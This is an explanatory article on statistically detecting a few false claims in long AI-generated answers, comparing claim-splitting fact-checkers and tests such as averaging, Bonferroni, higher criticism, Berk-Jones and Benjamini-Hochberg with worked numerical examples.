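# Detecting a few false claims in long AI-generated text

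## How long answers are checked, and three different questions a check can answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a report of several pages containing dozens or hundreds of factual claims. A claim here is a single statement that can be checked as true or false on its own. Checking every claim by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic checkers, most of which use language models themselves. The best-known early checkers dealt with answers that were full of errors. Finding one or two errors among a hundred claims is a different problem, and much of the difficulty is statistical.

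Suppose a model writes a report with 100 claims about a blood-pressure medicine. Ninety-nine are true, and one gives a maximum daily dose that is ten times too high. The report's factual precision, meaning the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 99%. The score is this high even though the dose may well be what the reader opened the report to find.

### The usual procedure

Most checkers work in four steps. To check the medicine report, a language model first splits it into separate claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "It" in "It came to market in 1995" with the medicine's name. The checker then gathers evidence on each claim, usually from a search engine. Next, a language model compares the claim with the evidence and gives the claim a score, or a verdict such as "supported". Last, a rule combines the claim scores into a result for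 the whole report. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same sequence as standard, but counts writing search queries as a separate step.

The evidence does not have to come from the web. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, study checkers that put the same question to the model several more times and measure how far the fresh answers back up each claim. With m fresh answers y₁ to yₘ, a claim s gets the confidence

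c(s) = (1/m) × [η(y₁, s) + … + η(yₘ, s)],

where η is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly an answer implies the claim. If eight of ten fresh answers clearly imply the dose and two do not, the dose gets a confidence of about 0.8. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, map out which retrieved passages support or contradict which claims, and compute from that map a probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 50%, and the checker labels it false if the evidence pulls it below that.

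Claim-level checking gives each claim its own score or verdict. Response-level checking gives the whole answer a single score or verdict, either by using a rule to combine the claim scores or by judging the answer in one reading.

The procedure goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had language models write short biographies, split each biography into "atomic facts" and checked every fact against Wikipedia. An answer y with n facts gets the score

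f(y) = (number of facts that Wikipedia supports) / n.

Every fact has the same weight here, so in the medicine report a wrong dose lowers the score as much as a wrong founding year for the manufacturer. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) add in *Beyond Precision* that precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. But Min and colleagues had a good reason to prefer a share to a yes-or-no verdict. ChatGPT scored 58.3% at the time and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, scored 42.5%, with about 26 to 35 facts per biography. At those error rates almost every biography contains a mistake, so a yes-or-no verdict would not have distinguished mediocre biographies from terrible ones.

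Wei and colleagues followed in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims by web search and works on topics other than biographies. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), SAFE also added a step that clears up vague references in the claims and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE also came with a score, F1@K, that gives credit for detail. K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should have. If S of an answer's n claims have support, precision is S/n, recall is S/K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. With K set at 50, the medicine report has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1, so its F1@50 is 2 × 0.99 × 1 / (0.99 + 1), or about 99.5%, which means the dangerous dose lowers the score by about half a percentage point.

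Song, Kim and Iyyer then argued that SAFE's relevance step throws out claims worth checking. Their VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences as context. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare five ways of training models to be more factual, and found that the choice of evidence source or judge model changed the results more than any of the training methods did.

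Split, search and verify was still the common approach in 2026, and some of the newest work tries to make it more efficient. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted about 107 searches per answer for SAFE, 36 for FActScore and 19 for VeriScore. Their own checker, a single trained model, uses about three. It groups related claims, searches only where its confidence is low, and reuses the evidence it finds.

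Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *ElementCheck* that when language models split text into claims, they sometimes cut sentences too finely or change their meaning. Their checker therefore verifies simple sentences whole. Any measure based on counting claims also depends on how the text is split. If one splitter found 100 claims in the medicine report and another found 140, the report's precision might rise from 99% to 99.3% even though it contained the same wrong dose.

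A holistic judge is a language model that grades the whole answer in one pass, without splitting it into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared holistic with claim-by-claim judging, using the same models, the same inputs and equally detailed instructions. On questions where the wrong answers repeat common misconceptions, claim-by-claim judging did at least as well with all four judge models, and significantly better with two. On questions where the weaker answers left out half of the reference answer, holistic judging was about 7 to 16 points more accurate. A likely reason is that a list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer omits. But Zhang's judges were given the correct answer and graded mostly short texts, so the comparison doesn't show how well a holistic judge would detect one error among a hundred claims.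 According to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), the correct text around an isolated error hides it when a checker assesses the response as one unit. This is plausible, and experiments with planted errors can test it.

### Estimation, detection and location

People want three different things from a checker, and the literature often conflates them. Estimation means finding what share of the claims is false. Detection means finding whether any claim is false, and its yes-or-no result is the any-error verdict. Location means finding which claims are false.

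FActScore is a tool for estimation. Xu and colleagues use detection to grade whole responses, counting a response as hallucinated if even one of its claims is. Claims that their checker cannot verify do not count as hallucinated, which makes the verdict more lenient than it sounds. Bouchard and colleagues allow for a cutoff either on each claim's score, for location, or on the combined score, for detection.

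A checker can answer one of these questions well and fail completely at another. A checker that approves every claim without examining any would put the medicine report's precision at 100%. The true figure is 99%, so the estimate is off by only one point, but the checker detects and locates nothing. A holistic judge that reads the report and correctly answers that it contains an error has succeeded at detection, but the reader still has 100 claims to go through. A claim-level checker might instead flag six claims, including the dose. This is very useful for location because the reader now has only six claims to look up. However, its 6% estimate of the false share is further from the true 1% than the 0% from the checker that approved everything.

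Min and colleagues found that one checker could estimate the share of supported facts more accurately than another but be worse at identifying the unsupported ones. On ChatGPT's biographies, a checker built on a small LLaMA model missed the true share of supported facts by 0.4 percentage points, while one built on ChatGPT missed it by 6.8. In identifying unsupported facts, the ChatGPT checker reached an F1 of 80.2 and the LLaMA checker 70.5. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that really lack support with the share of unsupported facts that the checker flags. The LLaMA checker wrongly approved some facts and wrongly rejected others, and these errors cancelled out in its estimate. The ChatGPT checker mostly erred by approving facts it should have rejected. Even random guessing came within 8.3 points of the true share, because the true share was not far from half.

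In that experiment, the approve-everything checker was about 42 points off on ChatGPT's biographies, but it is only one point off on the medicine report. So as false claims become rarer, a good estimate of their share becomes weaker evidence that a checker can find one.

### Power, false alarms and p-values

Statisticians begin a test with an assumption, which they reject only when the evidence against it is strong enough. Here, the assumption for a single claim is that it is true, and for a whole answer that all its claims are true.

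Suppose a checker gives each claim a suspicion score and raises an alarm when a score is above some cutoff. Its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a false claim is present. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when everything it examines is true. Neither number means much alone, since a checker that flags everything has a power of 100%. Zheng and colleagues report that, on a test set with human labels, the best version of their checker passed 36% of the unsupported claims as supported, and SAFE passed 66%, so their power per claim was about 64% and 34%, respectively.

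Separation, written μ, is how far false claims score above true ones on average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the scores of true claims follow a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of false claims follow the same curve centered at 2, so μ = 2. A cutoff of 1.64 then flags 5% of the true claims and 64% of the false ones. If μ were 3, the same cutoff would flag 91% of the false claims and still 5% of the true ones. Raising the cutoff would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer false claims.

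The p-value of a claim is the probability that a true claim would look at least as suspicious as this one. On the bell curve above, a score of 2 has a p-value of about 0.023, which does not mean that the claim has a 2.3% chance of being true. The medicine report has 99 true claims, and on average about two of them will reach a score of 2 by luck. With μ = 2, the false dose reaches it only half the time, so most of the claims in this report that look that bad are true. The probabilities that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compute are meant to be chances that a claim is true, so they are not p-values.

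### What length does to the any-error verdict

Suppose each claim in an answer is false with probability p, independently of the others. All n claims are true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% it grows as follows.

| Claims in the answer (n) | Expected factual precision | Expected number of false claims | Chance of at least one false claim |
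|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99% | 5 | 99.3% |

The model's per-claim reliability and expected precision are the same in every row, but the any-error verdict goes from usually "no" to almost always "yes" as answers get longer. At 500 claims, someone who answers "yes" without reading the text will be right 99% of the time, so the verdict provides almost no information. With a more accurate model, this happens only in longer answers. At p = 0.1%, the chance of an error in a 500-claim answer is 39%. Keeping the chance at 5% for a 100-claim answer requires that no more than about one claim in 1,950 be false. Because the two figures behave so differently, it helps to have both. For GPT-5, OpenAI charted the share of incorrect claims alongside the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim.

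Real errors are not independent. One wrong fact often leads to others, so errors bunch together in fewer answers. At an overall error rate of 1%, if false claims always came ten at a time, at most 10% of 100-claim answers could contain any. Bunching and uneven answer lengths may explain why one AI agent tested in *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) had hallucinated claims in 42% of its answers, when the formula gives about 55%. The value of p may also change over the course of an answer. Min and colleagues found that precision got worse towards the end of a biography. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no such systematic rise in errors, although its chart covers only answers of up to twelve claims. The table is therefore a rough guide to how fast the risk grows.

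The same arithmetic applies to the checker's mistakes. If p is the false alarm rate for a single claim, the formula gives the chance that a completely true answer sets off at least one alarm, again assuming the mistakes are independent. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of true claims will raise an alarm on 63% of flawless 100-claim reports. A checker with the 5% cutoff from the bell-curve example will raise one on 99.4% of them. It would almost certainly raise an alarm on the medicine report, and almost as certainly on a corrected copy with the right dose. A stricter cutoff for each claim reduces false alarms but makes the wrong dose easier to miss.

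## What theory predicts for averages, worst-claim scores and higher criticism as length grows

A checker that has scored 100 claims must still combine the scores into a verdict on the whole answer. It can average them, look only at the worst claim, or test whether more claims look somewhat suspicious than chance would produce. Statisticians compared these methods long before chatbots existed, for problems such as detecting an outbreak that has reached only a few districts or a covert signal on a few radio frequencies. Their results apply to claim scores with little change, and the methods differ a lot in how well they work as answers get longer.

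### The sparse mixture model

Most of this theory uses one model, which extends the earlier bell-curve example to n claims. The scores of true claims follow the standard bell curve, written N(0, 1), and those of false claims follow the same curve moved up by the separation μ, written N(μ, 1). The test has to choose between two situations:

H₀: every score comes from N(0, 1).

H₁: each score comes from N(μ, 1) with a small probability ε, and otherwise from N(0, 1).

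To see what happens in long answers, the theory ties both ε and μ to n:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n), with log the natural logarithm.

The exponent β sets how rare false claims are. An answer with n claims contains n × n^(−β) = n^(1−β) false ones on average. For 100 claims, that is one false claim when β = 1, about three when β = 3/4, and ten when β = 1/2.

The number r sets how much the false claims stand out. The formula for μ is based on the fact that the largest of n true scores usually lies near √(2 log n), which is about 3.0 for 100 claims and 3.7 for 1,000. If r = 1, a typical false claim scores about as high as the highest-scoring true one. With a smaller r, some true claims will usually score higher than a typical false claim.

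A checker with a separation of μ = 3 ranks a random false claim above a random true one 98% of the time, which is very good. With μ = 2 it does so 92% of the time, and with μ = 1.5 about 86%.

The model assumes that scores are independent, that all false claims have the same μ, and that the exact distribution of true claims' scores is known. Real checkers don't fully satisfy any of these assumptions, so the numbers below are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

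### Why an average hides a single error

Add up the n scores and divide by √n. If all the claims are true, the result follows N(0, 1) however long the answer is. Now suppose that s claims are false. Each adds μ to the sum on average, so the center of the curve moves from 0 to

sμ/√n.

The false claims contribute the same amount in a long answer as in a short one, but the random variation in the sum grows with √n. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff is 1.645 and the power is Φ(sμ/√n − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

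If a text has one false claim with μ = 3, the shift at 25 claims is 3/5 = 0.6, and the average has a power of about 15%. At 100 claims the shift is 0.3 and the power is 9%. At 400 claims the shift is 0.15 and the power is 7%, only slightly above the 5% power of a check that ignores the text and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time.

The Bonferroni test looks at the worst claim instead. It raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most α/n, so its cutoff gets stricter as the answer gets longer. With α = 5%, a claim needs a score of 2.88 to set it off in an answer with 25 claims, 3.29 with 100 and 3.66 with 400. A false claim with μ = 3 gets that far about 55%, 39% and 25% of the time. (The chance of any alarm is slightly higher, about 42% at 100 claims, because a true claim sometimes sets it off.)

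The worst-claim score also loses power with length, but much more slowly than the average. To catch a single false claim 80% of the time with the Bonferroni test, a checker needs μ of about 4.1 at 100 claims and 4.7 at 1,000. With the average, it needs about 25 and 79, and no checker comes close to either value.

Factual precision has the same weakness because it is an average of verdicts. Suppose a checker flags 5% of true claims. A flawless answer with 100 claims then gets five flags on average, give or take about two. Making one claim false, with μ = 3, raises the expected number of flags by less than one. Someone who saw measured precision fall from 95% to 94% could not tell whether a wrong dose or chance caused the drop.

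### A fixed number of errors or a fixed error rate

All of this assumed that the number of false claims stays at one while the answer grows. That is the right assumption for a reader who wants to know whether a check would catch one particular mistake in a long report. But a model that gets 1% of its claims wrong will make more mistakes in a longer answer. If a share p of the claims is false, then s = pn, and the shift in the average becomes

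pnμ/√n = pμ√n,

which grows with length. The average now gains power as the answer gets longer. The table compares the two assumptions for μ = 3 and a 5% false alarm rate. The Bonferroni columns give the chance of catching at least one false claim.

| Claims | Average, one false claim | Bonferroni, one false claim | Average, 1% false | Bonferroni, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 39% | 9% | 39% |
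| 400 | 7% | 25% | 15% | 69% |
| 2,500 | 6% | 13% | 44% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 8% | 91% | over 99% |

A claim that a check "gets better with length" or "breaks down with length" means little unless we know whether the number of errors or the error rate was held constant. With the same checker, power should fall as texts get longer if each contains one planted error, but rise if errors are planted at a constant rate.

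The Bonferroni test performs best throughout this table because μ = 3 makes individual false claims fairly easy to spot. With a weak checker, the order can reverse. If μ = 1 and 100 of 10,000 claims are false, the average has a power of 26%, while the Bonferroni test catches any of the false claims only about 3% of the time. The false claims don't stand out individually, but there are enough of them to shift the mean.

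### Higher criticism

Between these two cases lies a third, in which the false claims are too few to move the average and too faint for any one of them to stand out. Higher criticism is a test for this case. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, introduce it with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level, and is proud of the result. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring the excess like this:

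√n × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95).

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count of significant results exceeds the count expected by chance. A value of 2 or more would suggest that the results include some real effects. The psychologist's value is about −0.4.

For an answer with n claims, Tukey's formula amounts to counting flags at a 5% cutoff, so it has the weakness of factual precision. A stricter cutoff would suit a single conspicuous error better. In the example with 100 claims and μ = 3, the false claim raises the expected count by about 0.4 standard deviations at a 5% cutoff and by about 0.75 at a 1% cutoff. But the best cutoff depends on how many false claims there are and how suspicious they look, and nobody knows that in advance. Donoho and Jin's solution was to try every cutoff and keep the largest value. With the p-values sorted from smallest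 to largest, this gives

HC = the maximum over i of √n (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))).

Here the cutoff p(i) is the i-th smallest p-value. The share of claims at or below it is i/n. If every claim were true, the expected share would be p(i), so the excess is i/n − p(i). Multiplying the excess by √n and dividing by √(p(i)(1 − p(i))) converts it into standard deviations. The search usually stops at i = n/2 because an excess of unsuspicious claims is of no interest.

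Suppose the eight smallest p-values in an answer with 100 claims are the ones below, and that the other 92 look like ordinary luck.

| i | p(i) | True claims expected to look this bad | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
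| 8 | 0.012 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

The Bonferroni test does not flag this answer, because the smallest p-value is 0.002 and the cutoff is 0.0005. Higher criticism reaches 6.2, because eight claims have p-values of 0.012 or less. Chance would produce 1.2 such claims on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

A threshold of 2 is too low for higher criticism, because the formula takes the largest value over many cutoffs and so has many chances to be large by luck. Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, calculated that with 400 p-values a 5% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 4.83. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated sets of 1,000 to 125,000 p-values and got thresholds between 4.73 and 4.77. The threshold depends so little on n that about 4.8 should be close for 100 claims as well. The answer in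 the example scores 6.2, well above this threshold, so higher criticism raises an alarm.

The alarm doesn't identify which claims are false. About one of the eight suspicious claims is probably true, and the test doesn't indicate which one.

The result changes at a false alarm rate of 1%, because the smallest p-value raises the threshold to about 10. When the expected number of claims below a cutoff is only 0.04, the standard deviation of the count is 0.2, so a single claim below the cutoff puts the count 4.8 standard deviations above its mean. This happens by chance about 4% of the time, far more often than it would under a normal distribution. Donoho and Jin showed in 2004 that, for large t, the first term of the formula exceeds t by chance with a probability of about 1/t², which is 1% at t = 10.

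By the same arithmetic, a single false claim can raise the higher criticism score to 4.8 on its own only if its p-value is below about 0.04/n. The Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/n, so when one claim is false and the rest look ordinary, higher criticism behaves like a slightly stricter Bonferroni test. In the example with 100 claims and μ = 3, the false claim passes the higher criticism cutoff about 36% of the time, compared with 39% for Bonferroni.

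Donoho and Jin also proposed a modified version that skips p-values below 1/n. With 400 p-values, its thresholds are much lower, at 3.13 for a 5% false alarm rate and 3.91 for 1%, and it would raise an alarm about the eight p-values at either rate. But it is bad at detecting a single error. On average, one claim falls below a cutoff of 1/n by chance, with a standard deviation of about one, so k claims below the cutoff give a value of about k − 1. Even four aren't enough to pass the 5% threshold of 3.13. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, likewise call the modified version essentially powerless against one or two very large signals.

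### The detection boundary

How faint can the false claims be before no test can find them? There are two easy cases, which Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, describe. If μ stays fixed and the false share is well above 1/√n, the false claims shift the average visibly in a long enough answer. If μ is above √(2 log n), the worst claim gives the answer away. The hard cases have β between 1/2 and 1 and r below 1, and for these there is an exact limit, called the detection boundary:

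ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

If r is above ρ*(β), some test can tell the two situations apart with error probabilities that shrink to zero as n grows. If r is below it, every test's performance approaches guessing as n grows.

One can find the formula by asking which cutoff makes the false claims most visible. Write the cutoff as √(2q log n), and ignore factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. About n^(1−q) true claims will score above it, with a standard deviation of n^((1−q)/2). The number of false claims above it is about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). The excess, measured in standard deviations, is therefore n raised to the power

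(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

The false claims are detectable if some q makes this exponent positive. The exponent is largest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (β − 1/2), which gives the first line of the boundary. But raising the cutoff beyond q = 1 doesn't help, because hardly any true claims score that high. When r is above 1/4, 4r exceeds 1, so the best choice is q = 1. The exponent is then 1 − β − (1 − √r)², which gives the second line.

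A cutoff at q = 4r is a score of 2μ, twice that of a typical false claim. Donoho and Jin's 2004 simulation shows why this cutoff works even though few false claims reach it. They took a million scores and raised 1,000 of them by about 2.04. Around 500 of the raised scores exceed 2.04, but so do about 20,700 ordinary ones, and the excess is 3.5 standard deviations. At a cutoff of 4.08, only about 21 raised scores and 23 ordinary ones remain, but the excess is 4.4 standard deviations.

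A cutoff at q = 1 is essentially the Bonferroni test. Its boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, so it matches the best possible test when β is at least 3/4 and is weaker when β is smaller. Donoho and Jin proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common way to limit the share of flags that are wrong, has the same boundary as Bonferroni in this model.

Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, credits Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin with independently deriving the boundary. Their proofs used the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the scores are in the two situations and requires knowing β and r. Donoho and Jin then proved that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without requiring either value. Cai and Wu (2014), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the theory to scores that don't follow bell curves and to false claims of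 unequal strength, under some technical conditions. They trace the problem to Roland Dobrushin, who studied how to detect a signal on exactly one of many radar channels.

Here is the boundary in concrete numbers for an answer with 1,000 claims.

| β | False claims in 1,000 | Smallest detectable μ, best test | Smallest detectable μ, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | near 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
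| 0.75 | 6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

These values are rough because they come from a theory of infinitely long answers, but they show where higher criticism has an advantage over the worst-claim score. It has this advantage when an answer with n claims contains between about n^(1/4) and n^(1/2) false ones, which is 3 to 10 for 100 claims and 6 to 32 for 1,000. Even in that range the advantage can be small, such as about 0.2 standard deviations at β = 0.6. Higher criticism has no advantage when only one claim is false. In that case, the separation that any test needs grows as √(2 log n), from about 3.0 standard deviations at 100 claims to 3.7 at 1,000.

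If the error rate is constant, β falls as the answer gets longer, so the best kind of test changes too. Setting n^(−β) equal to the error rate gives the lengths at which the best kind changes.

| Error rate | One false claim expected (β = 1) | Higher criticism starts to beat Bonferroni (β = 3/4) | Average becomes competitive (β = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 claims | 54 claims | 400 claims |
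| 1% | 100 claims | 464 claims | 10,000 claims |
| 0.1% | 1,000 claims | 10,000 claims | 1,000,000 claims |

At an error rate of 1%, higher criticism starts to have an advantage at around 464 claims. But if errors are independent, almost every answer of that length contains a false claim, so a positive result adds little information. A positive result is more informative, and the advantage more useful, when errors cluster so that many long answers contain no false claims and a few contain half a dozen.

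### Slow convergence and the Berk-Jones test

The boundary describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and results approach that limit extremely slowly. The theory suggests a threshold for higher criticism of about √(2 log log n), which is 1.75 for 100 claims. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, simulated this threshold and found a false alarm rate of about 45% with 100 p-values and 46% with a million. He concluded that the theory of optimal detection is not very informative about samples of up to at least a million, and that simulation is a better way to compare tests. *ADELLE*, which describes a test for gene mapping, cites an estimate that the theory of higher criticism becomes accurate only at around 10^69 tests.

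So it is safer to use simulated thresholds than the formula. It also makes sense to consider other tests that reach the same boundary in theory but behave better in practice. The best known is the Berk-Jones test, which dates from 1979. It compares the same two shares as higher criticism, i/n and p(i), but uses a likelihood ratio instead of a number of standard deviations:

BJ = the maximum over i of √(2n [(i/n) log((i/n)/p(i)) + (1 − i/n) log((1 − i/n)/(1 − p(i)))]),

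where only terms with p(i) < i/n count. The likelihood ratio copes better with very small expected counts, so one unlucky claim has less influence on the threshold. With 400 p-values, Li and Siegmund put the threshold at 2.90 for a 5% false alarm rate and 3.45 for 1%. The eight p-values in the example give about 4.15. Berk-Jones would therefore raise an alarm at both rates, assuming that its threshold for 100 claims is similar, while ordinary higher criticism does so only at 5%.

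Moscovich and colleagues recommend an exact version that is easier to interpret. For each i, it computes the probability that the i-th smallest p-value would be at least as low as the one observed if all the claims were true, then takes the smallest of these probabilities. In the example, the chance that eight or more of 100 true claims have p-values of 0.012 or less is about 0.00003. Multiplying by 100, to correct for taking the smallest of 100 probabilities, still gives only about 0.3%.

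Li and Siegmund compared the tests by simulation. The number of false claims was random and their strength varied slightly, so the table gives averages.

| p-values | False alarm rate | False, on average | μ | Higher criticism | Modified version | Berk-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 4 | 4.0 | 91% | 51% | 87% |
| 400 | 5% | 40 | 1.5 | 54% | 73% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 5.0 | 67% | 4% | 60% |
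| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 2.0 | 11% | 78% | 79% |

Berk-Jones is a few points behind higher criticism when false claims are very rare, and far ahead when there are many faint false claims. Walther found the same pattern, with higher criticism ahead when β was above about 0.75 and Berk-Jones ahead below that. He proposed a third test, the average likelihood ratio, which did well in both ranges. *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases* (2017) also found higher criticism best for rare signals and Berk-Jones more robust overall.

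These comparisons leave out the simplest alternative, a Bonferroni test on the same p-values. It would have a power of about 90% in the first row of the table and 66% in the third, almost exactly the same as higher criticism. So where higher criticism beats Berk-Jones, it does so by acting as a Bonferroni test. In the second row, where 10% of the claims are false, a plain average of the scores would reach about 90% and beat all three tests. For a long answer with one or two errors, there is little reason to use anything more elaborate than the worst-claim score.

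### Unequal and clustered errors

Li and Fithian also argue that the worst-claim score is at a disadvantage in the standard model because the model assumes that all false claims have the same μ. This is unrealistic. A search may find a page that flatly contradicts a wrong dose, while a date that is off by one year looks fine. When strengths vary, the strongest of several false claims may stand out even if the typical one doesn't. Li and Fithian proved that if the strengths follow a bell curve, or a distribution in which extreme values are more common, then the Bonferroni test, which uses the worst-claim score, reaches the detection boundary for every β between 1/2 and 1.

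They also worked out the boundary for strengths that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ above 1. Detection is possible if β is below σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ = 2 the limit is 0.8, or about four false claims in 1,000. These strengths don't have to grow with n, because a longer answer has more false claims and so a greater chance that one is glaring. That doesn't help with a single false claim, which may be faint. For general use, Li and Fithian suggest combining the worst-claim score with a test based on the sum of the squared scores. The combination had high power in their simulations whether signals were rare or common.

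Claims can also differ in how easy they are to check. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, studied data in which some items carry more information than others. Higher criticism no longer reached the best possible boundary unless it was restricted to the more informative items, and the same restriction improved the Bonferroni test. Suppose a search finds useful evidence for only 40 of the 100 claims in an answer. Testing just those 40 relaxes the Bonferroni cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.00125 and raises the chance of catching a false claim with μ = 3 from 39% to 49%, but any false claim among the other 60 will be missed.

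The model places false claims at random, but in real text they may cluster, for instance when a language model misidentifies a person and then describes the wrong career. Kou and Walther (2019), in *Large-Scale inference with block structure*, showed that a test can find much fainter signals if they come in blocks. Suppose an answer has 25 paragraphs of four claims each, and all four claims in one paragraph are false with μ = 1.5. If the checker tests all 100 claims individually, at least one of the four false claims passes the Bonferroni cutoff only about 14% of the time. If the checker instead adds up the scores in each paragraph and divides by √4, the false paragraph has a separation of 3 among only 25 candidates, and the test detects it 55% of the time.

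The same step makes a lone error harder to detect. If a wrong dose with μ = 3 is in a paragraph with three true claims, the paragraph has a separation of 1.5, and the chance of catching the error falls from 39% to about 8%. Kou and Walther's tests therefore examine single items and blocks of many lengths together. Kou and Walther proved that in very large samples this approach loses little detection power when the signals are scattered.

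## Naming the false claims while limiting wrong flags

Flagging individual claims saves a reader work only if enough of the flags are right. The share of correct flags depends on both the checker's accuracy and how rare false claims are.

### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

A checker that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones is a good one, since this requires a separation of about 3.3 on the bell curves used so far. But if it examines 100 true claims, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

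Now suppose one of the 100 claims is false. On average the checker flags 0.9 false claims and 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 true ones, so about 31% of its flags are right. With one false claim among 1,000, it flags 0.9 false claims and about 20 true ones, so only about 4% of its flags are right.

In general, if a share p of the claims is false, and the checker flags a share w of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, then the share of flags that are right is about

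pw / (pw + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, this is close to pw/f, so it falls in proportion to the error rate. If a language model makes a tenth as many mistakes, the same checker's flags are roughly a tenth as likely to be right. Length has no effect of its own. At an error rate of 1%, about 31% of flags are right whether the answer has 100 claims or 10,000.

A stricter cutoff makes a larger share of flags correct but catches fewer false claims. For half of its flags to be correct when one claim in 1,000 is false, this checker could flag only about 0.05% of true claims. At that cutoff, it would catch 53% of false claims instead of 90%.

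### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni test can also name claims, by flagging every claim with a p-value of at most α/n. This keeps the chance of one or more wrong flags to at most α, which is stricter than many readers need. Someone who gets 20 flags may not mind if one is wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead. For a fact-checker, this is the expected share of flagged claims that are true, with the share counted as zero when there are no flags.

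1. Choose α, the highest acceptable false discovery rate.
2. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest i for which p(i) is at most iα/n.
4. Flag the i claims with the smallest p-values. If no i qualifies, flag nothing.

Here is a case with 20 claims and α = 5%. The 15 p-values that are not in the table are all above 0.05.

| i | p(i) | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
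|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni flags only the first claim. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four, because 4 is the largest i at which the p-value is at or below its cutoff. This includes the third claim, even though its p-value is above its own cutoff.

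The rule is based on an estimate of how many flags chance alone would produce. If all 20 claims were true, an average of 20 × 0.0095 = 0.19 of them would have a p-value of 0.0095 or less. Four claims do, so an estimated 0.19/4, or just under 5%, of these flags are wrong. Hemerik's *Multiple Testing* (2026) explains the procedure as a search for the highest p-value cutoff that keeps this estimated share of wrong flags at or below α.

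The gain over Bonferroni depends on how many claims are false. If 10 of 100 claims are false and μ = 3, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% flags roughly 60% of the false ones, while Bonferroni flags 39%. If only one is false, the gain is almost zero, because both methods use the cutoff α/n for the smallest p-value.

### An average over answers

Hemerik proves that if the p-values of true claims are independent and accurate, the false discovery rate is exactly α times the share of claims that are true. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) shows that some kinds of dependence between claims can push the rate above α.

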